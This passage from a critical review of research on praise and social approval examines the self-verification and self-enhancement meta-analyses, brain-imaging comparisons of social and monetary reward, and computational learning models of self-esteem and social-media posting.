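| Response | Studies | Self-enhancement (r) | Self-verification (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts about feedback, such as how accurate it is | 38 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Feelings after feedback | 25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
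| Seeking feedback or evaluators | 19 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The meta-analysis reports a significant lead for self-verification over self-enhancement in feedback seeking, but its margin of error is too small. It treats each of the 1,624 participants as a separate estimate of the difference between the two effects, when only the 19 studies supplied one. Using the number of studies, the 95% interval runs from 0.15 in favour of self-verification to 0.09 in favour of self-enhancement, so the difference is not significant. The differences for feelings and relationships remain significant after this correction, as does the difference for thoughts if the excluded studies stay out.

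If people's general liking for praise is about as strong as their preference for feedback that matches their self-views, the two roughly cancel in people with negative self-views. On average, these people would have little preference between praise and criticism. Swann makes the stronger claim that they prefer the critic.

The results also varied with how researchers asked the question. Self-verification had the larger effect when participants had to pick the feedback they would see (0.32 against 0.18), but self-enhancement had the larger effect when they rated how much they wanted each kind (0.41 against 0.27). Different studies used the two methods, so other differences between the studies may explain the reversal.

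Kwang and Swann also think that people stop looking for confirmation when criticism might mean rejection. They therefore classed studies of dating relationships as high-risk and most studies of marriage as low-risk. A marriage study counted as high-risk if the spouse had judged something essential, such as the participant's warmth or general worth. The classification is plausible, but Kwang and Swann devised it themselves, and with only five low-risk studies, moving one or two could noticeably change the averages.

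An experiment by Rudich and Vallacher, which Kwang and Swann excluded from their averages, shows the effect of rejection more directly. When the critic also seemed likely to reject the participant, the self-enhancement correlation was 0.60 and the self-verification correlation was −0.62, meaning that people with negative self-views favoured the admirer even more than people with positive self-views did. The experiment had only 50 participants, but the reversal was large.

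### Feelings follow praise and beliefs follow consistency

The proposed reconciliation is that the two motives affect different responses. Even people with negative self-views feel better after praise than after criticism, as Seih (2013) summarises the meta-analysis, but they find the criticism more believable. If Anna thinks she speaks badly, Tom's compliment can please her without convincing her. Her next choice of evaluator then depends on whether she wants to feel good or to hear something she believes. (How far feedback changes her beliefs is a separate question, which learning models address.)

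Ayduk's team considers this division premature because it relies on self-reported feelings. People may say that praise pleases them because they know it is supposed to, and a less deliberate measure might show a different reaction.

Kwang and Swann question whether feelings are the best guide to what people want. They suspect that praise is a learned reward, which people like because it usually comes with other good things, such as a pay rise or a new friend. Its appeal in the hurried choices doesn't show that it is unlearned, because people can also respond quickly to money, which is a learned reward.

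### Do people maximise approval?

The choice experiments count against the simplest version of this claim, in which people always choose the most favourable feedback available. In a less simple version, people also consider how that feedback might change. Suppose Tom rates Anna's speaking 8 out of 10, but she expects his rating to drop to 4 once he has heard her a few times. Another colleague already rates her 4 and will probably not change his mind. If Anna minds losing approval more than she enjoys having it briefly, she might choose the second colleague. Kwang and Swann themselves suggest that people avoid overly positive evaluators who might later be disappointed and leave.

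If this were the main reason, self-verification should be strongest when people choose someone to meet. In the meta-analysis, it was weaker for those choices (r = 0.17) than when people chose which feedback to see (r = 0.32). This comparison also spans different studies, but it suggests that people want confirmation even from someone they will have no chance to disappoint.

Trust in the evaluator explains the same choices better. Suppose Anna is 80% sure that she is a poor speaker, and thinks each evaluator is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a bad one, who is right half the time. By Bayes' rule, an evaluator who calls her a poor speaker has a 60% chance of being a good judge, while one who calls her gifted has a 34% chance. If Anna wants a competent judge, she should choose the critic, even if she has no wish to have her opinion of herself confirmed. This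 fits the participant who thought the critic knew more about her.

Trust does not explain everything, though. *The Trouble with Change* describes a study in which people who suspected that someone found them more likeable than they found themselves tried to correct the impression. Someone who only wanted accurate information could have ignored the favorable opinion. Perhaps these people wanted others to know them as they were, or feared disappointing them later.

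An experimenter could separate trust from self-verification by showing participants that both evaluators had been equally accurate about other people. If people with negative self-views still chose the critic, doubts about the admirer's judgement would be a less likely reason. The experimenter could also vary whether the critic seemed to accept the participant despite the criticism. Swann cites therapists who built warm relationships with patients and then gave them feedback that matched their self-views, some of it decidedly negative. Two weeks later the patients had higher self-esteem than a control group that received no feedback. The comparison does not separate the warmth from the feedback, so the patients may have benefited mainly from being liked by someone who knew their faults.

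## Brain responses to praise and being liked

Participants would find it harder to adjust their brain responses to praise than their reports of how it makes them feel. If praise works as a reward, it should activate brain regions that respond to other rewards, regardless of what participants report. Researchers usually compare praise with money, which they can give in exact amounts.

### Praise and money in the same people

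The best-known comparison comes from Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*. They scanned 19 people on two separate days. In the first session, participants gambled by picking one of three cards, and each pick won them 0, 30 or 60 yen. Their choices didn't affect their winnings, because the experimenters had fixed the total for each block of eight picks in advance as high, low or zero.

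Participants then filled in personality questionnaires and recorded video introductions of themselves. The experimenters told them that other people would judge them on this material and that they would see the judgments in the scanner. In the second session, each participant saw a photograph of themselves next to a word or phrase that supposedly described the impression they had made, but everyone saw the same words. The experimenters had grouped these into blocks of six that carried high, low or no social reward, using desirability ratings from a separate group of 33 people.

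As a control, participants also saw the impressions that other people had supposedly made, because a pleasant word might be nice to read no matter whom it describes.

Praise and money both activated the caudate nucleus and the putamen, two parts of the striatum. The overlap was on both sides of the brain but clearest on the left. In the left caudate, activity rose steadily with the amount of money and with the desirability of the praise. This makes the overlap stronger evidence of a shared response to reward, because a region that responded to anything on the screen would not respond more to larger rewards of both kinds. The overlap might still reflect attention, since people probably pay more attention to larger rewards.

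The study shows that praise and money both raise the signal in some of the same brain areas, in 19 people with an average age of about 22. The National Institute for Physiological Sciences went further than the data in its press release on the study, *Praise = money?* (2008), which said the results strongly suggest that the striatum processes social reward like monetary reward. Because the study averages the signal over whole blocks, it can't separate the moment when participants expected praise from the moment when they read it. It also doesn't show that praise is innately rewarding, since money produces the same response.

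### Waiting for a smile

Anna can look forward to Tom's reaction before he speaks. To separate this anticipation from the reaction itself, researchers use the social incentive delay task, adapted from an older task that used money. A cue shows Anna what she could win on this trial. After a short delay, a target flashes up, and she has to press a button before it disappears. If she presses it in time, she sees a smiling face. The program adjusts how long the target stays on the screen so that she succeeds about two-thirds of the time, however quick she is.

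Both the social and monetary versions of the task usually activate the ventral striatum. *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward*, a 2024 study of psychosis, found this when it compared high rewards with none. But in *Your smile won't affect me* (2023), with roughly 120 participants, the ventral striatum responded while people waited for a smile and not while they waited for money. This is weak evidence that smiles are special, because the response covered only two voxels on the right and three on the left, and the monetary stimuli were pictures of wallets, which participants found less rewarding than the faces. Other studies have often found a response to anticipated money, so the most likely explanation is that this version of the money task was dull.

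*Love is analogous to money in human brain* is a meta-analysis of brain activity during the anticipation of reward. It pooled 21 comparisons of social reward (696 people) and 94 of monetary reward (2,060 people), and found a common circuit for both. It pooled only peak coordinates, so it gives no effect sizes.

A later meta-analysis, *Mapping social reward and punishment processing in the human brain*, covered only the social task but did estimate effect sizes. Anticipating a social reward raised activity across a wide network, including the basal ganglia, the midbrain, the anterior insula (a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain) and the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. Anticipation had much the same effect on this network when participants were trying to avoid a social punishment, such as an angry face.

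The network is not specific to wanting approval. Some of its activity may reflect preparing to press a button quickly, which participants also do when they play for money. The two versions of the task would then produce overlapping brain maps even if the brain valued smiles and money separately.

People also differ in how much they enjoy company. In *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing* (2025), participants who said they preferred friendly, reciprocal relationships had a stronger response in the striatum when waiting for social rather than monetary rewards. This is consistent with the striatum tracking how much a reward is worth to each person. But the study had only 20 participants, and in a sample that small, even a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77.

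### Who does the liking, and how

The smiling faces in these tasks belong to strangers who have no opinion of the participant, so other researchers have tried to make the approval more personal. Davey's 2010 study looked at being liked by people the participants had rated highly, and Sherman's 2016 study at likes on photographs. A 2023 review, *On the relationship between the social brain, social connectedness, and wellbeing*, concludes that acceptance consistently activates the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

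Ruff and Fehr (2014), in *The neurobiology of rewards and values in social decision making*, describe a study in which participants learned whether someone they were romantically interested in was also interested in them. A match activated the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, while a rejection activated the anterior cingulate cortex. Participants wanted to be liked by the person in both cases, so the difference presumably came from whether the person liked them back and not from how attractive they found the person.

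*Media use and brain development during adolescence* (2018) reports that acceptance in a simulated chat room raised activity in the ventral striatum in children, adolescents and adults. The response was weaker in adolescents with depression. *The Effects of Social Feedback Through the "Like" Feature on Brain Activity*, a systematic review from 2025, covers studies that varied considerably in their methods and results. The striatum was active after negative as well as positive feedback, so its activity alone is not a reliable sign of approval. However, the review links the nucleus accumbens in particular to positive feedback.

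Many tasks also ask participants to guess who likes them, so participants can learn at the same time that they are liked and that they guessed correctly. *The Cerebellum and Striatum in Reward Processing* (2025) compared brain responses to correct and incorrect answers on positive trials in a social task and a monetary one. The ventral striatum responded more to correct answers in both tasks, and no single region differed significantly between them. Part of this similarity may be because people enjoy being right whatever the subject.

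*Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self* (2013) links brain responses to praise with social media use. Participants won money in a card game and, in another task, saw words that they thought someone had used to describe them. The experimenters sorted these words by how desirable each participant found them, so that they could compare very good descriptions with less good ones, much as they compared large wins with small ones. Participants used social media more if their nucleus accumbens responded more to gains in their own reputation than to gains in other people's.

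This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the brain response causes people to use social media. Heavy users might have learned to respond strongly to signs of approval because they see so many of them. The measure is also a difference between two responses, so a person can score high by caring a lot about their own reputation or by caring very little about anyone else's.

### One currency or two

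The brain may value money and social approval on a single scale, which neuroscientists call a "common currency". Someone deciding whether to spend Saturday on paid overtime or on preparing a talk that colleagues will admire could then compare the two values directly. Saxe and Haushofer (2008) suggested this in *For Love or Money*, a commentary on Izuma's study and on a study of social status by Zink and others in the same issue of the journal. Both studies had found reward signals in the striatum.

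Ruff and Fehr describe two ways the brain might value social events. In the extended common currency schema, one circuit assigns value to everything, including praise and money, but the regions that supply it with information differ depending on what is being valued. For example, a region that represents other people's intentions might supply information about praise, while other regions supply information about pay. In the social-valuation-specific schema, separate neurons evolved to value social events. These neurons do the same kind of calculation as the neurons that value money, and may sit next to them.

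Under the common-currency schema, equally valuable rewards should produce the same activity in the value regions, and only the connections with other regions should differ. Under the separate-valuation schema, the spatial pattern of activity within the value regions should differ as well. Ruff and Fehr point out that both schemas could be right, since the brain might use a shared circuit for some judgements and a dedicated one for others.

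Most of the imaging results reviewed show overlap, which favours a common currency. In one study, the increase in the orbitofrontal signal when people viewed more attractive faces also predicted how much money they would spend to see such faces. This link to spending is closer to what "currency" means than overlap is, but it concerns the pleasure of looking at someone, and being admired may work differently.

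On the other side, Ruff and Fehr cite studies in which money and social or erotic rewards activated partly different areas of the ventral striatum or the prefrontal cortex. They also cite an experiment with oxytocin, a hormone involved in social attachment. People given a placebo became less trusting after a partner betrayed them, and activity in their amygdala and caudate rose. Oxytocin greatly reduced both effects. Neither effect occurred in a lottery with the same stakes, so the response seems to depend on the betrayal rather than the lost money. But the experiment tested how people learn to distrust someone, which is rather different from enjoying that person's praise.

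A difference between brain maps for praise and money is hard to interpret unless the two rewards are worth the same to the participant. If a compliment is worth 20 yen to Anna, her striatum should respond less to it than to a win of 60 yen, even if the brain values both on a common scale. Few studies have varied the size of both rewards and measured how much participants valued them. Experimenters could ask people how much they would pay to see each judgment of them, then compare brain responses to that judgment and to a win of the same amount.

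*Differential neural and behavioural responses to social vs nonsocial rewards in adults* compared social and non-social pictures matched for pleasantness, arousal and basic visual properties. In 40 adults, the social pictures produced more activity in the amygdala, the medial orbitofrontal cortex and the right fusiform gyrus. The fusiform result is unsurprising because that region responds strongly to faces. The orbitofrontal result is more interesting because this is one of the regions that should respond similarly to equally good rewards if the brain values them in a common currency. However, the pictures did not show anyone approving of the participant.

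### Shared voxels and shared neurons

The overlap Izuma found is compatible with both schemas because each voxel contains many neurons. If a voxel had 1,000 neurons, and 100 fired for praise while a different 100 fired for money, the scanner would record a rise for each reward, just as it would if the same 100 fired both times. Analysts also commonly blur the images slightly to reduce noise, which mixes the signals of neighbouring voxels.

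Recordings from single neurons avoid this problem. In one study of monkeys, only 6% of neurons in the striatum carried information about both juice and pictures of other monkeys. Studies of pairs of non-social rewards have found similarly little overlap. In rats, about 8% of neurons in the nucleus accumbens responded to both juice and a drug, and a study of the ventral striatum in monkeys found none that did. If juice and drugs mostly use different neurons, the small overlap between juice and social pictures does not show that social rewards are special. The brain may have many partly separate populations of neurons, one for each kind of reward.

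Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards* (Wake and Izuma, 2017) reanalysed the 2008 scans with multivariate pattern analysis. The usual method tests whether a region as a whole is more active, while pattern analysis examines which voxels within the region are more active and which are less. The researchers left the images unblurred to preserve these differences. If praise and money use neurons that cluster in different places, the voxels that respond most to praise should differ from those that respond most to money.

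The researchers focused on the left putamen and left caudate, where responses to praise and to wins had overlapped most clearly. For each participant, they took the pattern of activity for high praise in half of the scanning runs and correlated it, voxel by voxel, with the pattern for large wins in the other half. The average correlation in the left caudate (87 voxels) was 0.069 (p = 0.019). The left putamen, right caudate and right putamen showed no significant correlation. The researchers also searched the rest of the striatum and found correlations of about 0.09 in the left nucleus accumbens and 0.11 in the right.

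Wake and Izuma also trained a computer program to distinguish high-reward blocks from no-reward blocks using activity in the left caudate. They then tested whether a program trained on one kind of reward could recognise the other, with chance accuracy at 50%.

| Program trained on | Correct on money | Correct on praise |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Praise | 55.3% | 56.6% |

All four results were significantly better than guessing, and the program trained on money did as well on praise as on money. However, Wake and Izuma had chosen this region because both rewards raised its activity in the same scans. A program that learned only "more activity means more reward" would pass the test, and they don't describe removing the region's average activity. The results in the table may therefore mostly repeat the 2008 finding.

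The correlations are better evidence because they ignore the average level and compare only the pattern, but they are very small. A correlation of 0.069 means that the praise pattern accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in the money pattern. The p-value is also one-tailed, and correcting for the four regions tested would raise it to about 0.08. Some of the similarity could also come from differences in blood supply, since voxels with a more responsive supply give a larger signal for any reward.

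Wake and Izuma conclude that a small subset of neurons probably encodes both praise and money, and that this supports the idea of a common currency. But they can't reliably infer the number of shared neurons from the size of the correlation. Noise in the scans would shrink the correlation even if praise and money activated exactly the same neurons, and two separate populations could produce similar patterns if they were concentrated in the same voxels.

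Another of Wake and Izuma's results is a reason for caution about what similar patterns mean. In all four regions, high praise for the participant produced a pattern similar to that for *faint* praise of someone else, whereas the patterns for praise and money were similar in only one. They suggest that participants enjoyed seeing others do badly, but they call this speculative. The pattern for faint praise of others was itself consistent between runs in only two of the four regions.

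### Recognising approval of oneself

The experimenters told Izuma's participants that the words were about them and put their photograph next to each word. Anna has to work this out herself when she hears Tom's remark. She has to understand it, realise that "the clearest of the day" refers to her talk, and judge whether he means it. Receiving money requires none of these steps, so comparing praise with money doesn't isolate them.

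Comparing high praise with no praise doesn't isolate them either, because in both conditions participants see their own photograph and read a verdict on themselves. Subtracting the brain activity in one condition from that in the other removes whatever the two share, including any activity that marks the verdict as being about the participant.

In *The salience of self, not social pain* (2018), participants waited to find out whether someone had liked or disliked them or another player. The right anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex were more active when the verdict would be about the participant. Participants didn't yet know whether it would be a like or a dislike, so this activity can't represent approval. It may help register that something relevant to oneself is about to happen. Comparing brain responses to verdicts on oneself and on others doesn't remove this activity.

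The medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, is another candidate. Izuma, Saito and Sadato consider it alongside the striatum in *The roles of the medial prefrontal cortex and striatum in reputation processing*. But Kawamichi, Sasaki and colleagues (2013) found in *Medial Prefrontal Cortex Activation Is Commonly Invoked by Reputation* that it responded to the reputation of a romantic partner as well as to the participant's own. People may take praise of a partner partly as praise of themselves. The region could equally be involved in thinking about anyone who matters to them.

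Observers can affect the brain's reward responses before they say anything or smile. Ruff and Fehr describe experiments in which the mere presence of observers changed responses in the ventral striatum while participants made risky choices or gave money away. The size of this change correlated with the change in participants' behaviour. Participants must have predicted what the observers would think, so a copy of the mechanism would need some way to make such predictions.

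Ruff and Fehr think that the information used to compute social values may come from regions that represent other people's thoughts, such as the temporoparietal junction, towards the back and side of the brain. Activity there sometimes rises and falls with activity in the value regions, but they add that researchers have not yet shown that these links are specific to social situations. Even a specific link would not show what information passes between the regions, or how the brain works out "he admires my talk" from a sentence and a tone of voice.

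An experimenter could get closer by showing everyone the same photographs and words, but telling participants that a computer had picked some of the words at random. Any difference in the response would then depend on believing that a person meant the praise. But participants would get that belief from the experimenter's instructions, whereas Anna has to form hers by watching Tom.

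## Mathematical models of learning from approval

A learning model predicts how much each piece of feedback will change what a person expects or feels, and researchers can check these predictions against what people do and report.

### Reward, expected value and prediction error

Lin, Adolphs and Rangel (2011), in *Social and monetary reward learning engage overlapping neural substrates*, distinguish three signals that a person needs to learn which choices lead to reward. The first is the value of each option before the choice, which is the reward the person expects from it. The second is the reward itself, which measures how good the outcome was. The third is the prediction error, which corrects the expected value for next time.

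Most of the models in this field use a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972:

prediction error = reward − expected value

new expected value = old expected value + η × prediction error

The learning rate η (eta) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose Anna expects a 5 out of 10 from Tom, her learning rate is 0.2, and he gives her an 8 three times in a row. Her errors are 3, then 2.4, then 1.92, and her expectation rises to 5.6, 6.08 and 6.46. The reward is the same every time, but the error shrinks as she learns what to expect.

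To fit the rule to behaviour, researchers also need to link expectations to choices. If a participant has to guess whether someone will approve of them, a common formula is:

probability of guessing "approve" = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V + b)/T))

V is the expected value, and T sets how consistently the guesses follow it. The bias b allows for people who guess that others will like them regardless of the evidence.

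*Behavioral and Neural Properties of Social Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Somerville and colleagues, 2011) tested whether people learn from peer acceptance in the same way as from basic rewards. Participants had to learn which peers gave positive feedback more often than others. Later researchers extended this kind of reinforcement learning model from what people expect of others to how they feel about themselves.

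### Feedback from 184 strangers

Will, Rutledge and colleagues (2017), in *Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem*, asked participants to upload a personal profile, supposedly for strangers to judge. A week later, 40 of them lay in a scanner and received computer-generated feedback that they were told came from 184 raters.

The experimenters told participants that they had sorted the raters into four groups by how often each rater approved of people in general. The groups approved of the participant 85, 70, 30 or 15% of the time. Participants knew the order of the groups but not the percentages. On each trial they saw a rater's name and the colour of the rater's group, guessed whether the rater liked them, and six seconds later saw a thumbs up or a thumbs down. On 24 trials they saw an empty circle instead. After every two or three trials they rated how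 good they felt about themselves at that moment, on a line from "very bad" to "very good".

Each participant received 80 approvals and 80 disapprovals. Only six approvals came from the harshest group and only six disapprovals came from the most generous group, so the most surprising feedback was also rare.

### The self-esteem equation

The model counts a thumbs up as +1, a thumbs down as −1 and no feedback as 0. It subtracts the expected value to get the social approval prediction error, which then has two uses. It updates what the participant expects from that group of raters, as in the rule above, and it changes the participant's self-esteem:

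self-esteem = w₀ + w₁ × (latest error + γ × the one before + γ² × the one before that + …) + noise

The baseline w₀ is the level to which self-esteem returns when nothing surprising happens. The weight w₁ sets how strongly errors affect self-esteem. The forgetting factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how long that effect lasts. The average fitted values were 0.73 for the baseline, 0.04 for the weight and 0.65 for the forgetting factor, with self-esteem on a scale from 0 to 1.

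Suppose a participant at baseline has learned what to expect from each group. On trials with feedback, raters who approve 85% of the time have an average value of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−1) = 0.70, and raters who approve 15% of the time have an average value of −0.70.

| Feedback | Expected value | Prediction error | Self-esteem afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval from the 85% group | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.742 |
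| Approval from the 15% group | −0.70 | 1.70 | 0.798 |
| Disapproval from the 15% group | −0.70 | −0.30 | 0.718 |
| Disapproval from the 85% group | 0.70 | −1.70 | 0.662 |
| No feedback from the 85% group | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0.702 |

Both approvals are the same reward, but the surprising one raises self-esteem by 0.068 and the expected one by only 0.012. The 0.068 increase fades to 65% of its original size after one trial without a surprise, and to about 8% after six.

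Self-esteem can be higher than usual when reward and error are both negative. Suppose a harsh rater approves of Anna and the next harsh rater, as expected, does not. The second reward is −1 and the error is −0.30, but her self-esteem is 0.73 + 0.65 × 0.068 − 0.012, or about 0.76. She still feels better about herself than usual because the first rater approved of her.

The published averages do not fit well with this coding of the feedback. They imply that participants initially expected +0.47 from the harshest group, which would be the average feedback from raters who approve about 74% of the time. Yet participants guessed that this group would like them on only 13% of trials. The paper also describes someone with no expectations as expecting 0.5, which would make sense on a scale from 0 to 1. If the team fitted the model on that scale, the changes in the table would be half as large but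 in the same order.

### Does the model need expectations?

The raw data suggest that changes in self-esteem depend slightly on what people expected, and not only on whether they received approval or disapproval. These changes correlated with feedback at 0.18. After controlling for feedback, they correlated with expectations at −0.06, meaning that people who had expected better gained slightly less self-esteem, or lost slightly more, from the same feedback.

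Will and colleagues also compared several models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which falls as a model fits more closely and rises with each extra fitted parameter, so a lower value is better. The table shows the models they fitted to both the guesses and the self-esteem ratings. The r² column gives the average share of the variation in a person's ratings that each model explained.

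| Model | r² | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Learned expectations, with a bias in guessing | 0.31 | −633 |
| Learned expectations, no bias | 0.29 | −378 |
| True approval rates known from the start, no learning | 0.25 | 409 |
| Learned expectations, plus a separate effect of expectations on self-esteem | 0.34 | −502 |

The last model had a slightly higher r² than the first, but not by enough to make up for the penalty on its extra parameter, so the first model ranked best. Will's team concludes that expectations affect self-esteem only through prediction errors, whereas in earlier work on mood, people also felt better when they merely knew that they might win something. The last model's higher r² is a reason to treat the team's conclusion as tentative.

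A model that ignores expectations cannot predict the guesses, so the researchers tested it on the self-esteem ratings alone. They compared it with a model in which expectations differed between groups but did not change. The model with expectations had an r² of 0.32, against 0.23 for the model without them, and its BIC was lower by 90. That difference is summed over 40 people, so it averages only about 2 points per person. The data favour prediction errors over plain approval, but not decisively.

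These models all give good and bad surprises the same weight. Leary expected people to be especially sensitive to losing acceptance, while Blackhart's meta-analysis found that acceptance changed self-esteem and rejection hardly did. Models with separate weights could have tested both ideas on the same data.

Participants might also have moved the cursor up after each thumbs up because they thought the experimenters expected it. To check, Will and colleagues had them watch feedback about another person and rate their own self-esteem again. The team reported that participants' self-esteem changed in this way only when they were being judged themselves. This makes compliance a less likely explanation, though participants could have guessed that only feedback about themselves was supposed to matter.

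### Errors in the striatum and updates in the prefrontal cortex

In the scanner, larger prediction errors correlated with more activity in the ventral striatum and the neighbouring subgenual anterior cingulate cortex. The model's predicted updates in self-esteem correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, though this result only just passed the corrected threshold (p = 0.047).

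In the model, an update in self-esteem is the weighted error minus the fading of earlier ones. With the average forgetting factor, errors and updates should correlate at about 0.9, so finding them in different brain regions in two separate analyses is weak evidence that the striatum computes the error and the prefrontal cortex turns it into self-esteem.

A similar problem affects the striatal result. In this task, prediction errors should correlate at about 0.8 with approval and disapproval themselves, assuming participants had learned the true rates. A region that responded only to approval or disapproval, regardless of expectations, would therefore appear to track prediction errors. To show that a region carries a prediction error, researchers need to find that its activity rises with the reward and, separately, falls with the expected value, but the paper reports only the combined measure.

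There is good reason to expect a real error signal in the ventral striatum, because it receives the dopamine signals that carry prediction errors. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* reports that these errors correlate with the scanner signal from this region in people. But most of this evidence comes from rewards other than approval.

### Recent change or a running tally?

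If self-esteem depends on prediction errors, it stays at the baseline in a person whom everyone approves of, or everyone dislikes, once that person has come to expect it, because there are no more errors. Will and colleagues therefore argue that self-esteem is closer to a measure of how much a person's social standing has changed recently than to a running tally of acceptance. With the average forgetting factor, the last six judgements carry about 92% of the total weight.

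This fits how participants behaved during the task. What it means for the fuel gauge of sociometer theory is less clear, because the researchers estimate each person's baseline self-esteem as a single number in the equation without explaining where it comes from. That number could reflect acceptance accumulated over a lifetime, which a single session could not detect. Will's team accepts that trait self-esteem reflects an accumulation of past appraisals, so the claim about recent change should apply only to state self-esteem.

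People also differed widely in how quickly they forgot. The forgetting factor, which has to lie between 0 and 1, had a standard deviation of 0.35. For some participants, a compliment probably stopped mattering within a trial or two, while for others the sum of errors may have worked much like a tally.

### People with very low or very high self-esteem

In *Neurocomputational mechanisms underpinning aberrant social learning in young adults with low self-esteem* (2020), Will, Moutoussis and colleagues repeated the task with 61 people from a sample of 2,402 young people. Thirty scored in the bottom tenth for self-esteem and 31 in the top tenth, and none had a current psychiatric diagnosis. The raters supposedly decided whether they would want to be friends with the participant, a judgment closer to relational value than a stranger's general approval.

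People with low and high self-esteem received equally favourable feedback, but those with low self-esteem guessed that raters liked them 47% of the time, compared with 53% for those with high self-esteem. Most of the difference came from guesses about the mildly generous raters, who approved 67% of the time. The low self-esteem group expected approval from these raters on 66% of trials, and the high self-esteem group expected it on 83%.

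In the fitted model, people with low self-esteem started with lower expectations and changed them more slowly. Their median learning rate was 0.01, compared with 0.05 in the other group. At a rate of 0.05, it takes about 14 pieces of feedback to close half the gap between what a person expects and what they get, compared with about 69 at 0.01. Someone who learns this slowly could receive a lot of approval and still expect to be disliked.

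The slow learning seems to be specific to feedback about oneself, since the groups with low and high self-esteem learned equally fast how much raters liked another person. However, the study had no comparison group with average self-esteem, so the people with high self-esteem could be the unusual ones. In simulations where only a quarter of the feedback was approving, low starting expectations were more realistic than high ones.

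The paper also states that errors have more influence on how people with low self-esteem feel about themselves. Their ratings did fluctuate more, but the fitted weight did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.12). The claim relies on an exploratory correlation of −0.36 between the weight and self-esteem on the day of the scan. Because the researchers recruited only people with very high or very low self-esteem, this correlation is probably stronger than it would be in the general population.

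If both findings hold, the same prediction error affects self-esteem and expectations of approval to different degrees. After Tom's compliment, Anna might feel much better about herself for an hour but still expect him to dislike her next talk. The weight and the learning rate were almost uncorrelated across participants (−0.07), which supports treating them as separate.

The brain results replicated in part. The team again found a correlation between errors and activity at the exact spot in the striatum identified in 2017 (p = 0.003). This is the most convincing imaging result in the two papers, although it doesn't solve the problem that errors are correlated with approval itself. Updates in self-esteem again correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but the peak was about 15 mm from the earlier one.

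The first study had also linked a stronger anterior insula response to errors with a mixture of low self-esteem, anxiety and depression. The second study found no such link (p = 0.53). The first study had identified this mixture by relating nine model parameters to eleven questionnaires in only 40 people, and with so many variables, some strong pattern is likely to appear by chance.

### Likes and the timing of posts

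Social media data come closer than self-esteem ratings to showing that approval is a reward in the behavioural sense, because participants in the self-esteem experiments did not have to do anything to get approval. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed over a million posts by about 4,200 people on Instagram and three discussion forums to test whether likes affect how soon someone posts again.

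They borrowed their model from research on how fast rats press a lever for food. Posting often takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes. For a wait of length τ (tau), the model computes:

net prediction error = likes − C/τ − R × τ

C is the person's cost of effort, and R is the average net reward they expect per unit of time. The effort term is large when the wait is short, and the last term is large when the wait is long. For a given C and R, the best wait is the square root of C/R, so it halves if R quadruples. After each post, the model updates R by a fraction of the error. It also adjusts the usual wait, for instance shortening it if the result was disappointing after a longer wait than last time.

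This model fitted about 70% of the Instagram users better than a model in which they posted at a constant average rate. When the estimated average reward was high, people waited about 18% less between posts, or roughly eight hours less. On the forums, the reduction ranged from 8 to 18%.

A constant posting rate is a weak baseline, and these data are observational. Someone on holiday, for example, may post more often and also get more likes because the pictures are better. Lindström's team therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received either 0 to 9 or 10 to 19 likes per post, switching from one range to the other halfway through. They waited about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce (p = 0.013). The effect is modest, but it shows that likes can work as a reward.

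*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera et al., 2026) later compared the learning model with stronger alternatives, fitting seven models to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. In some of these models, people post only from habit, keeping to about their recent pace whatever response they get. The best models combined habit with learning from reward, and they fitted better than Lindström's. People who posted more often relied more on habit.

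Turner's team also simulated data from each model. In the models with learning, simulated users posted again sooner after getting more likes than expected. Real users did too, but simulated users in the models without learning did not. This rules out pure habit as an explanation, but a good holiday could still explain the pattern by making a person's posts both more frequent and more popular for a while. None of the seven models includes such an effect.

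The study also tested for biased updating, in which people learn more from good surprises than from bad ones, by giving the model separate learning rates for positive and negative errors. This version fitted best in the first half of the data, but the single-rate version fitted best in the second, preregistered half. Turner and colleagues conclude there is little evidence for such a bias in how people respond to likes. People may still be biased when they judge their own character, which is a different kind of learning from deciding when to post.

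da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, applied Lindström's model to 16,613 Instagram users and found a learning rate 44% higher in adolescents than in adults. This sounds like a lot, but the standardised difference was tiny (d = 0.08), so if the rates followed a bell curve, about 53% of adolescents would be above the average adult.

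The researchers also simulated users with known learning rates and tried to recover those rates from the simulated posts. The true and recovered values correlated at only 0.18. The model can therefore detect a difference between large groups but can't reliably estimate any one person's learning rate. This makes the paper's exploratory link between individual learning rates and brain volumes hard to trust.

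In an experiment with 194 people, adolescents' mood dropped by about 6 points out of 100 when likes became scarce, and adults' by about 3. Everyone had the half with more likes first, so some of the drop may have been boredom. The change in likes had no detectable effect on how soon people posted, or at least none that differed by age. Lindström's experimental result still needs a clear replication.

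### Why the error does not reveal the reward function

In all of these models, the researchers decide what the reward is. Will's team made a thumbs up worth +1, and Lindström's team used the number of likes. The models start from that number and describe what happens next, but they don't describe the reward function, which is how a brain gets from a raised thumb, or from Tom's remark, to a number.

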